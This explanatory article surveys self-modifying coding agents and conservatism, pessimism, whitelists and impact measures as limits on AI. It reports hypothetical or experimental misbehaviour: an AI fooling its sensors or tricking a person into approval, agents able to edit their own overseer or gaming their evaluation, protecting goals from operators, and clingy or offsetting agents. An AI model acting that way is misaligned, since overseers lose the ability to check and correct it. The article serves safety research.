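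Neither result guarantees that an agent will be KANSI. The agent in the proof above already follows the best policy, so it has nothing to gain from better methods of thinking. A real system does have something to gain, and its present goals may favour changing its methods even when they rule out changing the goals themselves. An agent that protects its goals from its own edits may also have a reason to protect them from its operators' edits, the problem Soares and colleagues studied.

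The 2016 model formally defines an agent that cannot modify itself as an agent whose set of possible policies has only one member, which makes it a standard agent with a fixed policy. But building an outside tool, such as the calculator, does not count as self-modification in the model, because it belongs to the part of the action that affects the environment.

### Coding agents that edit themselves

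A large language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in code, known as scaffolding, that gives it instructions, tools and memory and controls when it runs. An agent could modify itself by editing its scaffolding, which changes how it uses the model, or by editing the weights of the model itself.

Since 2025, several research groups have built agents that edit their own scaffolding. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) introduced one called SICA. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced another, named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible to find in practice for most changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change on coding tasks instead. *Huxley-Gödel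 Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) changed how the search chooses which version to develop further. *Hyperagents* extended the DGM so that it can also rewrite the procedure that produces its modifications.

The table gives the main coding results. SWE-bench Verified contains real problems from Python software projects, and Polyglot contains tasks in several programming languages. The groups used different models and sets of tasks, so the results cannot be used to rank the systems.

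| System | What it can edit | What stays fixed | Tasks solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Its whole codebase, including its oversight program | Model weights | 17% to 53% on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | Model weights; the selection of versions; the step that suggests improvements | 20.0% to 50.0% on part of SWE-bench Verified; 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot |
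| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Scaffolding, prompts and control logic | Model weights and architecture | 53.2% to 61.4% on all of SWE-bench Verified |
| DGM with hyperagents | Its code for doing tasks and its code for modifying itself | Model weights, tests and task data; the selection of versions in the main experiments | 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot |

The DGM starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a version from its archive. That version examines the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new version and discards it if it does not run or can no longer edit code. High-scoring versions are more likely to be picked, but any version in the archive can be. This proved useful, because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents.

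SICA always builds on the version with the highest utility so far, where

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

and the system halves U if the agent runs out of time. The formula rewards an agent for being cheap and fast as well as accurate.

Many of the edits resemble Yudkowsky's calculators. SICA could at first change a file only by overwriting all of it, so it wrote tools for smaller edits, and later a tool that finds where a program defines a given name. The DGM added a routine that makes several attempts at a problem and has a model choose the best. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, reports that Live-SWE-Agent improves its tools while it is running. In each case, the network stays the same and new code outside it changes how the work gets done. Researchers asked for these improvements, so they are not evidence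 that an AI would build such tools against its makers' wishes. They do show that a system's abilities can change while its weights stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 200 SWE-bench tasks. It solved 19.0% in their starting scaffolding and 59.5% in the scaffolding that the DGM had developed with an older model.

Better scaffolding helps less when the model is already good at the task. Robeyns and colleagues also ran SICA on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions and found little improvement. One of its models, o3-mini, scored 87% and 79% on the two tests by itself, while the whole agent averaged 76%. They suspected the added reasoning steps interrupted the model's own reasoning. The main SICA result comes from a single run of 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000. Progress was uneven, with the SWE-bench score falling from 44% to 27% in one round and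 rising to 53% in the next.

People supervising a self-modifying system also can't learn much about how capable later versions could become by testing the current one. Wang and colleagues measured how well the scores used by SICA and the DGM predicted the best result among a version's descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.44 for SICA's score and 0.29 for the DGM's. Their own measure, which pools the results of a version's whole line of descent, reached 0.78. Starting from the same agent, which scored 40% on these tasks, their system reached 56.7%, the DGM 53.3% and SICA 50.0%.

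### Can a system improve how it improves?

The original DGM uses a fixed, human-written step to choose where the agent looks for improvements. This works for coding because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself, which isn't true of an agent that gets better at judging research papers. *Hyperagents* therefore puts the code that does the task and the code that modifies the system into a single program, and lets the system edit all of it.

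Zhang and colleagues ran this version on two very different tasks at once. In one, it predicted whether conferences had accepted research papers, and its accuracy rose from 0 to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing AI reviewer. The starting figure of 0 exaggerates the gain, because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. In the other task, it wrote reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot, and its score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The system did not significantly outperform a DGM that people had adapted to each task by hand.

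A transfer experiment tested more directly whether the system had become better at improving agents. The team took systems that had developed on paper review and robotics and gave them a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Over 50 rounds, with the code for making modifications kept fixed, the score rose from 0 to 0.630. The gain was 0.620 when the team transferred only the code for making modifications, but 0.100 when they transferred only the code for doing tasks. The earlier runs had produced useful general methods, including a record of how each version performed and a memory of what had worked. The evidence that such gains build on one another is weaker. After 200 rounds in which the system could edit everything again, starting from a transferred system led to a score of 0.640 and starting fresh led to 0.610, and the difference was not significant. The team acknowledges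 that the results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

These experiments bear on the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Nearly all the gains were on tasks that a computer can score automatically, as one would expect from Christiano's point about testing. Paper review is a partial exception. The system learned to match human judgements, but people had already made those judgements, and the test did not measure the quality of the reviews. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also made a preliminary attempt to use the DGM to reduce hallucination (models making things up). None of this work tested whether a self-editing system can help with alignment problems whose solutions people find hard to judge.

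### Limits in the experiments

All of these systems ran with a partial ban on self-modification. In *Hyperagents*, the agent could not change the model, the tests, the task data or the number of rounds. The team fixed these partly to keep it from gaming its evaluation, and ran its code in isolated containers without general internet access. These are small demonstrations of limited self-modification, and none tested the limits against a system capable of looking for ways around them. SICA includes a separate model that checks the agent every 30 seconds by default and can stop it, but SICA can edit this overseer's code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggested exploring the opposite arrangement, in which an unmodifiable part can evaluate and halt the rest.

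In these systems, the code that changes is easier to understand than the network that stays fixed, although Yudkowsky had hoped that an AI that did not modify itself would be easier to monitor. The edits are ordinary program code, and the DGM's archive lets people trace each version back to the first, but the network's learned computation is mostly unknown. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warned, however, that repeated modification might make an agent's logic increasingly complex and uninterpretable.

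The researchers see the fixed parts as both a safeguard and a limitation. The DGM paper proposes that future agents rewrite their own training scripts to update the model itself, and *Hyperagents* reports a preliminary experiment in which the system could change how it selects versions. An AI may also affect its own successor without editing itself. Robeyns and colleagues give the example of AlphaEvolve, a coding agent intended partly to optimise computing infrastructure. Its improvements may speed up the training of the language model it runs on. A rule against self-modification would not obviously cover this, because the agent is only improving the computers.

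## Can an AI stay close to the examples it was shown?

If an AI's algorithms are fixed and known, its operators may have to describe a task by labelling examples. Conservatism is a proposal for how the AI should generalise from them. The AI learns a whitelist by inferring what is permitted from examples that people have approved. Many different whitelists fit the same examples, so the AI needs one that is narrow enough to be safe but wide enough to be useful.

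### Choosing among rules that fit

In machine learning, a concept is a rule that includes or excludes examples, as Yudkowsky explained in an earlier essay, *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* uses a concept that includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but excludes 4, 14 and 28. At least four rules fit these examples.

| Rule | How many numbers it accepts | Type of rule |
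|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many | Simple |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | Simple and conservative |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | Slightly more complicated, more conservative |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | Memorised |

A learner designed to choose the simplest rule picks "all odd numbers". It then accepts −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which are odd but otherwise unlike the examples. The memorised rule avoids this mistake, but it never accepts anything new. A conservative rule lies between the two.

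Yudkowsky gave no formula for weighing simplicity against narrowness. One commenter on Arbital doubted that the memorised list is more complicated than the rule about primes, because a learner would need to see more numbers before it was worth defining a prime. Taylor and colleagues were unsure what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, or whether such concepts form a natural category.

### The burrito problem

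In Yudkowsky's main example, a Task AGI has to make a real burrito that people can eat safely. Suppose people show the AI five burritos and five other things. The simplest rule that separates them need not exclude poison. If the designers add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, the AI may still not learn to avoid ricin. If they add ricin, it may not learn to avoid radioactive iodine. To exclude every danger this way, the designers would have to think of each one in advance.

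A conservative rule would rely more on the positive examples, which only need to be free of poison. A poisoned burrito differs from all of them, so a narrow enough rule excludes it. But the rule must still allow a sixth burrito that isn't molecule-for-molecule identical to one of the first five.

Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a more general version of the problem. If an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often set the others to extreme values. Here, the amount of toxin is a variable that the learned rule leaves out.

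The rule also has to apply to burritos and not to images of them, because a safe burrito and a poisonous one can look the same to a camera. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to draw its boundary around the causes of its sensory data. This is difficult because the AI has only the data to learn from. Taylor and colleagues sketched one approach, using the goal of putting a sandwich in a room. People first create a state G that certainly contains a sandwich. The AI then scores any other state S by its distance from G, using a compressed description φ:

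U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖

Suppose the AI instead props a photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera, puts a rock on the scale and tricks a person into pressing the approval button. The sensors give the same readings as they would for a sandwich, but moving the camera would expose the photograph. If φ keeps whatever helps to predict future readings, it may therefore distinguish the photograph and rock from a real sandwich. An AI could still defeat this by connecting its sensors to a simulation that also supplied the right future readings. Taylor and colleagues suggested preventing φ from changing suddenly from one state to the next, but they had not formalised or tested the idea.

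### Conservative planning

Conservative planning applies the same idea to the AI's methods. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them, as people usually do, rather than build nanomachines to assemble it. Similarly, an AI that has watched players walk around in a computer game would push a box along the floor even if it could fly.

Yudkowsky meant staying close to approved examples partly as a backup for other limits. Suppose an impact measure has a loophole, and the AI plans to turn all matter within reach into pink cars. The plan would probably include taking stars apart. Nothing in the approved examples resembles that step, so the AI would not take it automatically.

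Sometimes an unusual method is better. If a nanomachine could make the burrito with fewer side effects than any ordinary plan, the AI could flag that step for an operator to check.

Conservatism can't fix a badly chosen goal. In an example on Arbital, people train an AI to produce smiles. With the simplest concept of a smile, it might fill the world with microscopic smiley faces. With a conservative concept and conservative planning, it might make real people smile by giving them an existing drug such as heroin. Yudkowsky considered this closer to what people intended, but not a solution.

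### Would an ordinary learner find the narrow concept?

Christiano doubted that researchers needed to work on conservative concepts separately. In a comment on Arbital, Christiano (2016) suggested giving the AI a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean. The AI would then make the object most likely to be a burrito, not the most burrito-like one.

Yudkowsky was not convinced that this would avoid extremes. If the AI had seen fresh burritos labelled as good and stale ones as bad, it might make something even less stale than any real burrito. It might also learn to model the people doing the labelling, and make a strange object whose appearance left them absolutely certain that it was a burrito. He accepted that an AI that considered enough hypotheses might be conservative anyway. But for systems not far above human ability, he thought it might be easier to build conservatism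 in directly.

Three days later, Christiano distinguished two cases. In the first, the AI must work out the intended meaning of "burrito" from examples alone, and he felt "hopeless" about this. In the second, people have a process that can identify a burrito, given enough time, and they reward the AI when it makes one. Any learner able to grasp the concept "definitely a burrito" could then use it to earn a high reward, so the designers would not have to do anything special to make it conservative.

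Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a judge that the AI could not take over or fool with an unknown poison. Christiano replied that the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the AI. A judge that examined about 1% of the burritos could use 50 times the resources on each one that the AI used to make it. The judge could also assess a plan before the AI acted and inspect the AI's computation. Christiano still said that the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win. His argument removes the need for conservative concepts only if someone solves that problem.

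### Penalising false positives

Other commenters thought that existing techniques might already produce conservative concepts. One proposed training a classifier to minimise

loss = 100(1 − λ) × (false positive rate) + (1 − λ) × (false negative rate) + λ × complexity

where λ sets the importance of simplicity. This makes wrongly accepting something 100 times as costly as wrongly rejecting it.

The number example shows why this may not be enough. "All odd numbers" and "odd numbers from 3 to 19" both classify all seven examples correctly, so the learner chooses by complexity alone and picks the simpler rule, "all odd numbers". The penalty has no effect on mistakes that the examples don't reveal. A reply in the thread, apparently from Yudkowsky, made the similar point that the examples may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about.

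The commenter who wrote the formula thought that any remaining difference must come from detecting ambiguity, as in KWIK learning. Taylor and colleagues suggested defining a conservative concept as the set of things that are unambiguously positive. A KWIK learner that considered the first three rules in the table would accept 7, since all three allow it, but would ask about 9 and 21. If it also considered the memorised rule, it would have to ask about 7 too, so the result depends heavily on which hypotheses the designers include. A variant of KWIK covers cases where none of the hypotheses is correct, but even for simple linear rules the number of questions may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

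### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, proved a guarantee for an idealised agent that avoids new kinds of events. The agent has a set of world-models, which are hypotheses about how its actions lead to observations and rewards. It takes the most probable models until together they cover more than a chosen share β of its belief, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case:

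max over policies π of [ min over the chosen models ν of V_ν(π) ]

Here V_ν(π) is the expected reward of π if model ν is true, with later rewards counting for less. Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent sometimes lets a mentor choose the action. The mentor can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent always defers if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

Let E be an event that has not yet happened. With at least the following probability, the agent never causes E for the first time by an action it chose itself, however long it runs:

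1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

Here μ is the true environment, w(μ) is the probability the agent gave it at the start, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on E. For any given E, designers can bring this probability as close to 1 as they like by raising β, even if they don't know how to describe E.

The proof uses a hypothetical world μ_E that is identical to the real one until E happens, after which the reward is zero forever. No observation before E can distinguish the two worlds. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep μ_E among its chosen models, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent prefers another action or defers to the mentor.

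The constant c_E is the ratio of w(μ_E) to w(μ), so the denominator is w(μ_E). If the agent initially gave μ_E a probability of one in a million, a 99% guarantee would require β to be 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter noted that letting the mentor act for a while first could make the requirement less strict in practice.

The guarantee has several assumptions:

- The true environment is one of the agent's world-models.
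- The models include every world that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory.
- A program can detect E from the agent's history and next action within related limits.
- The true rewards never fall below some fixed positive number.

The mentor may still cause E, so people must trust the mentor not to. The theorem also applies to harmless events, so the agent may avoid a new recipe as well as a new poison.

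Cohen and Hutter also proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and that its chance of asking for help approaches zero, if its hypotheses about the mentor include the true one. In one example where the agent does better than the mentor, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. However, these results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long they take. The agent can also be computed only when its class of models is very simple, so this formal definition of conservatism has not yet led to a practical system.

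Conservative offline reinforcement learning is a related, more practical approach. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot try actions for itself, so it may overestimate the value of actions missing from the record. Conservative methods lower these estimates or keep the agent close to the recorded behaviour.

### Can current systems recognise the unfamiliar?

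An AI that stays close to its examples must at least detect when an input is unlike them. For instance, a food-sorting machine should detect foreign material that might cause an allergic reaction. Researchers study this as out-of-distribution detection. A detector typically gives each input a score and treats the input as familiar if the score is above a threshold.

AUROC, a common measure of performance, is the chance that the detector scores a random familiar input above a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports that the detector ReAct, on a standard image network, reached about 73% and 82% on two sets of unfamiliar images that resemble the familiar ones, and between 91% and 95% on three less similar sets.

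A detector that succeeds on one kind of unfamiliar input may fail on another. In *RankOOD* (2025), a detector trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, scored 98% at recognising handwritten digits as unfamiliar. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with different categories, it scored 44%, worse than guessing. Showing a detector examples of unfamiliar images doesn't necessarily help. One method that uses such examples, compared in *AOE* (2026), scored 99.9% on one set of similar images but 77% on CIFAR-10, presumably because its training examples resembled the first set more closely. Similarly, teaching an AI about botulinum may not prepare it for a test on ricin.

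More accurate classifiers aren't necessarily better at detecting inputs unlike their training examples. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same network, each trained differently, in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. Detection improved with accuracy up to the standard version's 76%, then declined slightly among more accurate versions. No detector was best for every training method.

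These tests used images that nobody had chosen to fool the detector being tested. An AI that searches for the highest-scoring object poses a harder problem. Taylor and colleagues noted that such a search tends to find adversarial examples, strange inputs that a classifier confidently gets wrong. A commenter on Arbital had suggested that training on adversarial examples might produce more conservative concepts, but Taylor and colleagues pointed out that people may struggle to label these inputs correctly, and that models trained on many of them are still fooled by others.

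### Searching inside the boundary

Yudkowsky recognised the same weakness in conservatism. Even a narrow concept may include a few dangerous things, and a powerful optimiser might find them. He suggested that the AI could treat something as exceptional if it were the only permitted item with some special property that the optimiser was selecting for. But any event the AI plans has the special property of being planned by the AI, so the test might flag everything.

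Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied this weakness in a method that developers already used to train leading language models. Developers start with a base model that imitates human text, then train it to earn reward while penalising it for moving too far from the base model. They measure the distance by KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ β) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / β(a) )

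In this formula, π(a) and β(a) are the probabilities that the trained agent and the base model give to action a. The penalty is large if the agent often does something that the base model would almost never do.

The base model only approximates the people it imitates. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the base model gives it a 1% chance because it cannot rule the action out. An agent that matches the base model, and so takes the action 1% of the time, has zero divergence from the base model but infinite divergence from the people.

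Cohen and colleagues proved that an ideal imitator leaves a much larger gap. After a simple event that has never happened before, the imitator can't reliably predict how people would behave. The agent can wait for such an event and then switch to a policy with nearly the highest possible reward, while adding little divergence from the imitator. More training data hardly helps, because simple new events keep occurring.

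They then tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher and received reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. With a divergence budget of 20 for the whole conversation, it learned to say nothing, because the student's empty replies received a safe, neutral score. With a budget of 10, it did this less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo compared the conversations and rated the base model's above the budget-20 agent's 89% of the time and above the budget-10 agent's 85% of the time.

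Silence is a mild failure, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that current systems were too weak to show the full problem. But the experiment supports the concern about narrow boundaries. The teacher stayed within a fairly tight limit on its distance from human-like behaviour and still did something people would hardly ever do. In longer conversations, the proportion of empty replies stayed about the same under the tighter limit and rose under the looser one.

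Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of several plausible models of the people it imitates. An action therefore gets zero probability if even one model gives it zero. When the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask for help. As long as the true model of the people is among those considered, an agent that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the people. Cohen and colleagues could not test the remedy, because nobody yet knows how to approximate such an imitator in practice.

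## Can an AI be limited to a list of permitted effects?

A conservative AI learns which things it may make, such as an edible burrito. Researchers have also tried to whitelist effects, so that people approve some and the AI has a reason to avoid all others. With either approach, the designers don't have to think of every harm in advance. A whitelist of effects applies to the result whatever means the AI chooses, unlike a rule about which tools it may use.

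In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout, proposed a whitelist of permitted effects for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to earn reward. In his example, a vase stands in the path of a robot that must move a box across a room. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they would then need one for everything else in the room.

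### Effects as changes in belief

Turner's agent divides the world into objects and keeps a probability for each thing that an object might be. An effect is a change in these beliefs after the agent acts. To teach the agent what it may do, people show it demonstrations, such as videos of others making acceptable changes, and each kind of change in them goes on the whitelist. The agent then loses reward in proportion to how much probability moves between categories in ways that the whitelist does not permit:

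R̄(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − Penalty_W(s, s′)

Here R is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, and W is the whitelist.

Some illustrative numbers show how this protects the vase. Before the robot moves, it assigns probability 0.80 to the object in its path being a vase, 0.10 to its being shards and 0.10 to its being something else. After a collision, the probabilities are 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, so 0.75 has moved from "vase" to "shards". Suppose that the penalty equals this amount, that delivering the box scores 1, and that the delay from walking around the vase subtracts 0.2. The robot scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 if it breaks the vase and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it walks around, so it walks around without having been told that vases matter. But if the delay subtracted 0.9, the robot would break the vase, because the penalty discourages unlisted effects but does not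 forbid them.

Each whitelisted change has a direction, so permission to repair a broken vase does not include permission to break one.

Fixed categories are crude, so Turner also suggested a version that represents each object as a point in a latent space, a learned map on which similar objects should lie close together. The agent scores a change from z₁ to z₂ by its distance from the nearest change on the whitelist:

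Dissimilarity(z₁, z₂) = min over whitelisted changes z_start → z_end of [ d(z₁, z_start) + d(z₂, z_end) ]

where d is ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose that the map is a single line, with a dirty plate at 2 and a clean plate at 5, and that the whitelist contains only washing the plate. Washing a bowl, which moves it from 2.3 to 5.4, scores 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Dirtying the clean plate scores 3 + 3 = 6. The agent can therefore extend its permission from plates to bowls and still treat the opposite change as very different. Turner thought that this needed further investigation.

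A whitelist avoids one difficulty with measuring total impact because it can treat some effects differently from others. In Taylor and colleagues' house-building example, it could permit the benefits to the person who moves in and still penalise demolishing the neighbours' houses for materials. It could also block some ways of cheating. For example, an agent that has to find a path of blue tiles and has a can of blue paint would lose reward for painting red tiles blue.

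### What Turner tested

Turner compared a whitelisting agent with an ordinary Q-learning agent, which learns how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation. Both agents ran in 100 randomly generated gridworlds, simulated rooms of up to 5 × 5 squares. They earned reward for reaching a goal square quickly, and the task did not explicitly penalise breaking objects. Turner simulated imperfect vision by drawing the agent's confidence in each object's true category from a normal distribution centred on 0.8, with varying amounts of noise.

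With reasonable amounts of noise, the whitelisting agent finished every level without a side effect, while the ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases. As noise increased, the whitelisting agent failed to finish up to 10 of the 100 levels.

Effect whitelisting has been tested in a toy setting, but only against an ordinary agent with no protection against side effects. The test therefore cannot show that a whitelist works better than another safeguard. Turner also acknowledged that he had made the problem easier by assuming a "friendly ontology", a set of categories that suits the objects in the world. He was fairly confident that whitelisting would help in the short and medium term, but sceptical that it would work in much more capable systems.

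### Clinginess and offsetting

Turner called an agent clingy if it prevents other people's effects as well as its own. An agent that loses reward whenever a vase becomes shards has a reason to prevent a person from breaking one. It might find it easiest to put everything relevant into some kind of protected stasis before doing its task. A commenter named Abram considered this the most damning problem. In his view, a safeguard should at least not make a well-aligned AI worse, and a clingy AI might try to take control of everything within reach to keep it from changing. Turner, who had already called the problem "a gaping hole in the heart of impact measures", did not dispute this.

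Another commenter suggested penalising the agent only for changes that would not have happened if it had done nothing. Turner replied that people also react to what the agent does. If someone is startled by the robot and drops a vase, the robot is penalised because the vase would not have broken had the robot done nothing, so the robot has a reason to control the person. He concluded that whitelisting comes close to what designers want when the agent is alone, but that when other people are present, it does not count restricting their freedom as a side effect.

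Offsetting is a different failure, in which an agent does something good and then cancels it to keep its measured impact low. For example, it might cure people of cancer and then kill the same number. Turner claimed that whitelisting avoids this. The commenter was not convinced, because the whitelist would have to include all the important long-term results of a cure, such as longer lives, and capturing them all seems hard. Turner replied that the problem comes from clinginess. A clingy agent counts anything the survivors later break against itself, so it might cure its patients and then put them in stasis. He argued that an agent that wasn't clingy would have no reason to do this. But he did not have a whitelist without clinginess, so his reply depends on solving that problem.

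### Incomplete lists and unsuitable categories

No set of demonstrations will include every acceptable change. Turner considered this tolerable because he thought an incomplete whitelist would lead to missed opportunities rather than unsafe behaviour. If a missing entry kept blocking otherwise good plans, the agent could ask a person to add it. He wanted the agent to be indifferent to the answer, so that it would have no reason to manipulate the person, but he warned that people might still approve the wrong entries. His defence assumes that doing less is safe, but a clingy agent can do harm by preventing a harmless change that nobody thought to add to the whitelist.

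The agent could fill some gaps in the list by generalising, but a commenter's traffic-light example shows that this can be dangerous. To let an agent paint any tile any colour, its designers would have to permit each change separately, including both red to blue and blue to red. With ten colours, there are 90 such changes. The demonstrations won't include them all, so the agent should infer that if it may paint a red tile blue, it may also paint a blue tile red. But if an agent controls traffic lights and has permission to turn a red light green, the same inference would let it turn a green light red, which may be unsafe.

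The latent space does not remove this difficulty. If the whitelist contains a change from z₁ to z₂, the formula gives the reverse change a score of at most 2 × d(z₁, z₂). Red and green lights are nearly the same object, so they may lie close together, and the penalty for the reverse change would then be small. Designers could force them apart only if they already knew that direction matters for lights and not for tiles. Turner conceded that he did not see how to expect reasonable generalisation here, though he was unsure how large a problem it was. He was willing to accept an agent that was still penalised somewhat for painting tiles in colours it had not seen in a demonstration.

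The penalty also depends on how the agent describes the world. Turner gave several examples of effects that it would miss:

- Passing a strong magnet over a hard drive destroys the data, but the object is still a hard drive.
- An agent that filters out small changes in belief as noise might cause a harmful change slowly enough to avoid the penalty.
- An agent that may not break a floor into tiles could come to see the floor as a collection of tiles. Removing them would then no longer count as breaking anything.

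The last of these could happen just because the agent learned more, without any intention to cheat. Turner thought it would be hard to prove that a whitelist keeps its meaning when an agent revises its categories. Abram added that a penalty on changes in belief gives the agent a reason to learn as little as possible. Turner had also noticed this and saw it as part of the wider problem of making an agent want to know what the world is really like.

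### Asking before changing anything

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) used a stricter kind of whitelist. Its robot has to turn off a switch in a building with carpets, doors and boxes. The robot describes the building as a list of features, such as whether a carpet is clean or where a box stands. Some features are free, meaning the user has said the robot may change them, and others are locked. The rest are unknown, and the robot treats them as locked until the user says otherwise.

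The robot plans with a constraint instead of a penalty. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that it takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. It solves

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), subject to x(s, a) = 0 in every state where a locked or unknown feature has changed

along with further constraints that make x consistent with how the building works. If any plan satisfies these conditions, the robot finds the best one, and that plan never changes a feature without permission. No reward is large enough to buy an exception. However, the guarantee requires a complete model of what every action does, and it covers only the features on the list.

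Treating every unknown feature as locked can make the robot slow or leave it with no plan at all, so it may ask the user questions. To spare the user, it first discards features that no optimal plan would change, whatever the answers. In the example, these are one of the doors and one of the boxes. It then asks a single query about at most k of the remaining features, where the designers choose k. It picks the query q with the smallest worst-case regret:

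regret(q) = max over other queries q′ and sets of changeable features C of [ u(q′, C) − u(q, C) ]

u(q, C) is the value of the best safe plan once the user has answered q, if C contains the features that the user actually allows the robot to change. In 1,500 simulated trials with ten carpets, this method always matched an exhaustive search over the relevant features and took less time. Finding the relevant features takes the most computation. With n of them, the robot may have to solve the planning problem 2ⁿ times, although a shortcut eliminated 11 of the 16 cases in the switch example.

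This method improves on a safe plan that the robot already has. Without one, the robot may in the worst case have to ask about every unknown feature. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, therefore studied how to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. In one example, the robot has two routes, one that changes features A and B and another that changes A and C. The user allows A with probability 0.5, and B and C with probability 0.6 each. If the robot concentrates on the route most likely to be safe, and first asks about the feature on it most likely to be allowed, it needs 2.24 questions on average. It needs only 1.7 if it starts with A, because a "no" rules out both routes. Finding the best question took about 41 seconds in simulations with 14 carpets, but Zhang and colleagues found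 quicker rules that did nearly as well.

In the comments on his post, Turner welcomed the 2018 method's guarantee but thought the method would be hard to use outside toy problems. Someone has to list the features in advance, and their number grows quickly as the world becomes more complex. It is also unclear how a real robot would decide whether a door slightly ajar counts as open. Under Turner's own method, an agent could accept an unlisted effect in return for a large reward, which he considered an advantage. It is one if the reward reflects what people want, but otherwise the safeguard has to stop the agent from pursuing a harmful plan that earns a large reward.

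### Measuring impact without a list

Both kinds of whitelist need people to supply something about the particular world in which the agent works, whether categories, demonstrations or features. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, argued that methods based on predefined features, or on penalties for each possible disruption, may be enough for a narrow set of environments. They thought such methods unlikely to scale to complex and varied ones because they need so much human input. They looked instead for a general measure of disruption. At each step the agent receives

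r − β × d(current state; baseline state)

where r is the task reward, d measures how far the world is from a baseline, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable β, an agent would walk around a vase to avoid a penalty, but would still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is larger and there is no other way to earn it.

Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

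d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ max( R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0 )

The sum runs over every possible state s, and |S| is the number of states. R(x; y) is close to 1 if the agent can get from x to y quickly and 0 if it cannot get there at all. Suppose that a room has 100 possible arrangements and that speed does not matter. If the agent could reach all 100 from the baseline but only 40 after pushing a box into a corner, the penalty is 0.6. If it instead pushes the box along a wall and can still reach 90, the penalty is 0.1. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases if neither push is fully reversible. It also gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

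Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in small gridworlds built to expose bad incentives. The choice of baseline determined whether the failures Turner had described occurred.

| Baseline | What the agent compares the present with | Failure it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Interference: it takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a person cannot eat it |
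| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Offsetting: it saves a vase from the belt, collects the reward and puts the vase back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Neither, in these tests |

Interference is a form of clinginess. The starting-state baseline causes it by penalizing the agent for irreversible changes no matter who makes them, and the person's meal is such a change. The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting because it penalizes the agent only once for moving the vase, when the agent earns the reward. After that, the baseline includes the rescued vase.

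A direct stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the broken vase is already part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore had the agent predict, for each action, what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing, and compare that with what would happen if it skipped the action. With this correction, relative reachability avoided all the bad behaviours in the three main gridworlds.

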